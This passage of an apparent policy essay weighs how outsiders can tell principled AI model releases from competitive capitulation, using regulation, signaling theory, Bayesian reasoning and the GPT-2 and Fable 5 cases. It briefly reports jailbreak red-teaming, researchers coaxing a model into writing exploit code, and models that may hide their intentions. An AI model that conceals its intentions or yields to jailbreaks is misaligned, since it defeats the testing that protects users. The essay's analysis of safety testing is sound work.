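These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of those that scored zero on security, such as Adobe, do not mainly build frontier models. The study also cannot show whether a company would have done the same without a promise. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and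 included no monitoring. They recommend that companies publish a progress report six months after making a promise.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
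|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a lab releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside labs, makes labs liable for harm their models do to third parties without being told to, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would do most to enforce release conditions, because the lab would need permission first and would gain nothing by breaking a promise quietly. The SAFE AI Act would do more about internal use, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Amodei has proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. If a law required embedded evaluators, a lab could no longer end their access when it disliked their findings.

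### Investors, customers and bonds

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave investors a new way to punish misleading statements about safety. Suppose a listed lab tells investors that it only releases models that outside testers have passed, then releases one that failed. If the share price falls when this becomes known, people who bought shares in the meantime can sue. They generally have to show that the lab knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, although companies face stricter rules for the documents they use to sell their shares. The damages could be far larger than a state fine. A 1 percent fall in the share price of a company worth $1 trillion reduces its value by $10 billion.

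Investors sue over lost money, however, and a broken safety promise may not cost them any. If the shares rise after an early release, nobody has a claim. Lawyers may also advise a lab to replace its promises with hopes and goals, which are much harder to sue over. Anthropic made a similar change before its listing, replacing its promise to pause with a roadmap of goals.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind can sue over that balance. People who own no shares cannot bring such a case. Courts give a lot of freedom to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

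People harmed by a model can sue for negligence, even if they own no shares in the lab. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from such claims. Liability gives a lab a reason to keep its conditions, because a court might treat a broken safety promise as evidence of negligence. But victims may not be able to prove which model an attacker used, and no company could pay for the worst disasters.

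Customers could write release conditions into their contracts, such as a right to cancel if a lab lowers its pass mark. No such contract is publicly known, and most customers would rather have the new model sooner. Contracts can also create pressure to release if a lab has promised a customer its next model by a certain date. Anthropic's responsible officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's policy, which should catch some such promises.

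A bond that a lab would forfeit if it broke its conditions would be a more direct penalty, as the theory of commitment suggests, but no lab is known to have posted one. The bond would have to be large enough to outweigh the sales lost by waiting. If the lab with $14 billion in revenue expected to lose 5 percent of its sales while it waited behind a rival, a three-month wait would cost it about $175 million. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford a bond of that size, so refusing to post one would suggest that it wanted to stay free to drop its conditions.

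### The case against strong enforcement

Strong enforcement can lock in mistakes. If a regulator had enforced Anthropic's early rule on models that could copy themselves, for example, the company might have spent months on safeguards that it later judged unnecessary. Legislatures correct mistakes more slowly than companies do, and AI changes faster than most things legislatures regulate.

Delay also postpones a model's benefits. Officials, like a lab's safety officer, may be too cautious because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits it missed because of an unnecessary delay.

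A regulator usually knows less about a model than the people who built it. Embedded evaluators can narrow this gap. But even after seeing extensive private data, METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Giving more outsiders access also gives thieves more targets. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

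Labs may also respond to strong enforcement by promising less. If a court can enforce every release condition, a cautious lawyer will advise a lab to set none. Enforcement could then make voluntary conditions more reliable but rarer, unless the law required labs to set some.

These objections are strongest against giving an official open-ended discretion over releases, and weaker against a narrow power to hold a lab to a test it chose itself. If Model X fails its 300-attempt test, a regulator needs no special knowledge of AI to see that the lab has not met its condition. The regulator could be allowed to block the release for 30 days at a time, with published reasons and a right of appeal, so a mistaken decision would usually delay a release by a month or two. This would work well for misuse, where testers can count successful attacks, but less well for a model that may be hiding its intentions,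 because nobody yet has a clear pass-or-fail test for that.

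## How can outsiders tell a principled release from giving in to competition?

When a lab releases a model it had withheld, it nearly always says that its safeguards are now good enough. It would say this whether the safeguards had improved or it was unwilling to keep losing customers to a rival. Google gave a similar assurance about Bard against the advice of its own reviewers. Outsiders therefore learn little from the announcement and have to look at what the lab did before and after it.

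A lab that hurries to release a model before a rival has not given in to competition if its safeguards work, because its stated reason for withholding the model no longer holds. Outsiders can rarely establish what executives were thinking, so they should focus on whether the lab had dealt with the original danger before release.

### What a less serious lab would not copy

Economists use the word signal for a choice that reveals something about the person who makes it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can recognize productive workers before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 2 for the employer and others produce 1. Each unit of education costs the more productive workers 0.5 in money and effort, and the less productive workers 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who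 gets the education keeps 1.25 after its cost, which is better than earning 1 without it. A less productive worker would keep only 0.5, so he is better off without it. The employer can therefore identify the more productive workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful.

This works only because education is less of a burden for the productive workers. If it were the same burden for everyone, all the workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

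Suppose any lab gains 100 from a reputation for caution (the numbers are invented). A lab that means to wait for good safeguards anyway loses 40 by publishing a strict pass mark, mainly in flexibility. A lab that means to launch as soon as a rival does loses 150, because it will have to wait against its wishes or break its word in public. So only the first lab publishes a pass mark. Both labs would donate 60 to safety research to gain the same reputation, so a donation of that size wouldn't help outsiders tell them apart.

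Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a country's leaders can show that they are serious. They can tie their hands, for example by publicly making a commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which costs money whatever happens next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. A lab ties its hands when it publishes a test or posts a bond, and sinks costs when it turns customers away. Tying its hands may force it to keep withholding a model that has turned out to be safe.

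Some expensive actions also help a lab that is in a hurry. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing troops costs money but also makes victory more likely, and showed that leaders may therefore still bluff. Similarly, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. This was expensive, but a lab that only wanted to launch as early as possible would have done the same.

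In Spence's job-market signaling model, employers learn how productive workers are after hiring them and can correct their beliefs. Outsiders may never learn whether a lab gave in to competition, so they may keep trusting a signal that doesn't distinguish principled releases from those made under pressure.

### Seven tests

The most useful test is whether the lab published its release condition before it withheld the model, or at least on the same day, because a lab that writes its condition when it releases the model can choose one it already meets. A condition without a measure, such as "adequate safeguards", deserves only partial credit.

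An outsider can compare what the lab knew about the danger when it withheld the model with what it knew when it released it. New test results, patches or safeguards count as new evidence. If the only new fact is a rival's model, the lab has to justify the release by marginal risk, meaning the risk its model adds to what is already available. The comparison is more reliable if the lab reports the same test on both dates, because a lab that introduces a new test at launch may have chosen it for its good result.

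Outsiders can check whether the lab amended its policy shortly before the release, and whether the amended rule applied to the model in question. A lab that loosens a rule a month before a launch may have expected to fail the old one. Announcing the change openly counts in the lab's favor. Mowshowitz criticized Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite but considered it much better than silently changing the policy right before a release.

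Outside testing is most convincing when the testers finish before the launch and can publish their findings. A lab with weak safeguards risks more by inviting such testers than a lab with strong ones, so the invitation is a signal, in Spence's sense, that a lab's safeguards are strong.

Outsiders can ask what the lab gave up. Lost sales, disabled features and a shrinking lead all count, but only if the lab could have avoided them. A lab that could not have served more customers gives up little by turning them away.

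Outsiders can check whether the lab withdrew or tightened anything after the release. A lab that cares about the original danger will repair a newly discovered weakness even if doing so annoys customers. If the lab relaxes its filters soon after launch, it may just be reducing false alarms, so outsiders should ask for evidence that the filters still catch dangerous requests.

Withholding a model when no rival is pressing for its release proves little by itself, but outsiders can compare it with how the lab behaves once a rival appears. Google kept Meena and LaMDA from the general public while no rival had a popular chatbot, then announced Bard 68 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This suggests that competition determined the timing.

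### Adding up the evidence

The tests will often give conflicting results, but Bayes' rule can combine them. We start with the odds that a release was principled and multiply them by a ratio for each piece of evidence. Each ratio is how often we would see that evidence in principled releases divided by how often we would see it when labs give in. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

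| Evidence | Seen in principled releases | Seen when labs give in | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed a test published in advance | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for principle |
| The launch came within two weeks of a rival's | 20% | 40% | 2 to 1 against |
| The lab loosened its policy in the month before | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 against |

Suppose all three are true of a release, and we start from even odds that it was principled. The passed test raises the odds to 3 to 1. The timing of the launch halves them to 3 to 2, and the loosened policy divides them by three, to 1 to 2, or a one in three chance. Someone who started at 3 to 1 in the lab's favor would end at 3 to 2, or 60 percent, and someone who started at 1 to 3 would end at 1 to 6, or about 14 percent.

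This calculation treats the launch date and the policy change as independent, but they may share a cause. Suppose an annual conference leads most labs to launch in the same two weeks, and labs usually revise their policies before a big launch. Any lab that loosened its policy in the previous month would then also launch close to a rival, whether or not it was giving in. In that case, the launch date adds no evidence beyond the policy change, so we should count only the policy change's 3 to 1 against, which brings the odds back to even.

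A different shared cause would make the evidence worse for the lab. The lab might have heard about the rival's plans and loosened its policy in order to launch in time. Suppose 24 percent of labs that give in do both, while principled labs do both only by coincidence, in 2 percent of cases (20 percent of 10 percent). The two facts together are then 12 times as likely if the lab gave in, which lowers the odds that the release was principled to 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance. An outsider therefore needs to know why the two things happened together.

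We should use a ratio of 3 to 1 for the passed test only if the test was hard. If nearly any model would have passed, we should ignore the result, and the original calculation would give odds of 1 to 6.

### The case of GPT-2

OpenAI's release of the full GPT-2 and Anthropic's release of Fable 5 both give mixed results.

| Test | GPT-2, November 2019 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition public in advance | No | Yes, but no pass mark |
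| What changed | Some evidence, and copies by others | Safeguards and test results |
| Policy loosened beforehand | No policy existed | In February, but not on hacking |
| Outside checks | Four research partners | Several testers, at least one unfinished |
| What the lab gave up | Little money | Some sales and part of its lead |
| Tightened after release | Impossible with published weights | Yes, under government pressure |
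| Patience without a rival | About six months | About two months after the announcement |

The best argument that OpenAI acted on principle is its timing. It withheld the full model for six months while nobody else had published a model of the same size. After two students published one in late August, OpenAI waited about ten more weeks, which would be odd if it were giving in to competition. It also gave the weights away, so the copies were not taking paying customers from it.

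However, OpenAI never stated a condition for release, and a lab that had simply decided that withholding was pointless could have written the same November announcement.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was probably not a capitulation to competition, because withholding the model protected little once others had copied it. But OpenAI emphasized this reason less than its own evidence, which was weaker. Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI would have published the model that autumn if nobody had copied it. An internal memo from before late August recommending release would considerably strengthen the case that the decision was principled.

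### The case of Fable 5

Anthropic had more to gain commercially from Fable 5, but it also had more evidence. At the launch, it described its April condition as new safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". This is at least as demanding as its April wording about blocking the most dangerous outputs, so Anthropic had not quietly lowered the standard.

It had also tested the safeguards. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defenses, and the model complied with none, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. However, the partner sent only single requests, and a serious attacker would try a long conversation.

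Anthropic also accepted some disadvantages by sending most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8, even though it had cited hacking as its reason for withholding Mythos Preview. No rival was selling the public an equally capable model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic gave in to competition.

Most of the evidence for commercial pressure is evidence of haste. Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in "a brief initial testing window". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, since a lab that only wanted to sell would have preferred to leave it out. But without an equal rival on the market, Anthropic could have let the institute finish. Anthropic had also said it wanted to release the model quickly, and it had investors to think about. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*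 (2026), the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May and by late July was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The policy test is awkward for Anthropic because, by Amodei's account, it first had Mythos-class models in February, the same month it dropped its promise to pause. The change did not affect how the policy treated hacking, but it removed a threshold for AI research that a model stronger than Opus 4.6 might well have crossed.

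Events after the launch give limited support to both sides. The US government imposed its June export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything Amazon reported, and concluded that the technique had exposed no dangerous ability unique to Fable 5. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and accepted more false alarms during ordinary programming.

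Tightening the safeguards would be better evidence of principle if Anthropic had done it while it was free to keep selling the model. With the model off the market, the company had a commercial reason to satisfy the government. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That is reassuring, though outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of their view.

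On balance, the release of Fable 5 looks like a principled decision made in a hurry. The missing evidence includes a pass mark from before June, the institute's final result, and the success rate of skilled attackers who were allowed many attempts. It would also help to know what Anthropic had heard about rivals' next models. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If testers had found one soon after the launch and Anthropic had kept selling the model without fixing it, the release would look much less principled.

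### Calvin's list and Amodei's

A lab's wider record can inform an outsider's initial estimate of whether a release is principled, but in October 2026 two people drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's record. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices had leaked, and critics thought it would override too much state law. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had addressed details but missed the main objection. On October 19 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, made a similar complaint and, according to Mowshowitz, listed nine things that made him doubt the company.

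Four of them were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks. Two were about Anthropic's safety rules, including the end of its promise to pause. The others were the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for hacking by Claude. Anthropic later retracted that claim.

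Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. He regarded the items about speed as ordinary business and pointed out that they came before his call for slower progress. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill, the remark and the letter better. The table lists five of his examples and, for each, whether a lab that meant to give in would have copied it.

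| Amodei's example | Would a less serious lab copy it? |
|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular | Perhaps not, though the law also binds rivals |
| Strict biological safeguards, which competitors use as a selling point against Anthropic | Probably not for long, since it loses customers every month |
| Withholding Mythos-class models until June | Perhaps, if it gained publicity or lacked computing power |
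| Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China | Perhaps, since this also pleases US officials and makes copying harder |
| Giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund | Yes, since goodwill is useful to any lab about to list its shares |

The biological safeguards are the best signal on the list. Amodei defended them by citing worrying results from trials and possible attempts to use Claude for bioweapons, which Anthropic had blocked. But a lab could be sincere about all nine decisions and still speed up the race, so his list does not rebut Calvin's complaints about speed. Amodei and Calvin also chose their own examples, and only the decision about Mythos-class models directly concerns when to release a withheld model.

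Amodei's defense of his strategy may be more informative than his list. Mowshowitz accepted that the choices on the list had been expensive, but thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. Amodei's defense, as Constantin reports it, is that showing how to build AI responsibly only works if the company doing it is at the frontier. A company that believes this can give up part of a lead, but has a principled-sounding reason not to fall behind. We should therefore expect more restraint from Anthropic when it is ahead, and by Amodei's account it was several months ahead when it withheld its Mythos-class models.

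### When the rival is a good reason

A lab can have a good reason to launch soon after a rival. If the rival's model already gives attackers everything the withheld model would, the lab can reasonably release its own, and an honest lab will give that as its reason. Suppose the lab in the Bayesian example had published a competitor clause that allowed an immediate launch in that case, and outsiders had confirmed that the case had arisen. Principled labs would then launch within two weeks of a rival about as often as labs that give in, so the launch date would no longer count against the lab. The odds that the release was principled would rise from 1:2 to 1:1.

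To count as principled, a release must follow a clause that the lab adopted before the rival's launch. The clause for Model X requires the rival's model to have been on sale for 30 days, so releasing Model X within two weeks of the rival's launch would count heavily against the lab.

### Publicity and computing power

A lab may benefit from withholding a model, because a model that is too dangerous to sell sounds impressive, as critics of GPT-2 complained in 2019. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as telling such critics to ask whether AI companies had kept their promises to benefit the world, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". But publicity benefits sincere and insincere labs alike, so outsiders should check the danger instead of the motive. They could do so for Mythos Preview by examining the flaws that Anthropic published. Axios also reported a test in which Mythos took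 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. Security experts would have had strong reason to dispute that result if it had been false.

A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. A lab that cannot serve a large model to millions of people could present the shortage as caution. Anthropic was short of capacity in June. It planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once capacity allowed, while customers who paid by usage kept full access. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5, which suggests but doesn't prove that it needed even more computing power.

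However, a lab that lacked only capacity would probably have sold what it had to the highest bidders, whereas Anthropic promised its partners free use. Limited capacity may have made the decision easier. It also means Anthropic gave up less, because it could not have sold the model to everyone in April anyway. Outsiders would need to know how many customers it could have served that spring to judge how much less. Amodei's four months also include February and March, when any lab would have been testing a new model, so the sacrifice lasted less than four months.

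### A pause that investors like

Anthropic's shares rose 7 percent after the announcement of the November pauses. At the company's May valuation, that rise would be worth about $68 billion, probably far more than it could lose in sales from a six-week delay in training. The company cannot spend a higher share price directly, but its executives and staff own shares, so a pause that raises the price makes them richer and is poor evidence of sacrifice.

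Anthropic had other reasons to look careful that month. Nolan reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

The rise does not show that Anthropic paused for the money. The test of its sincerity is what it expected to lose when it decided, and it could not have been sure how investors would react. But other labs have now seen investors welcome a pause, so the next one to announce a short delay will deserve less credit.

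In April 2026 Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic would use its rivals' behavior as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of risk. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at important cost to itself. A six-week pause during which the share price rose hardly meets that standard. The evidence of restraint would be much stronger if the company kept delaying general release for months after a rival launched a better model, even as customers left and its shares fell.
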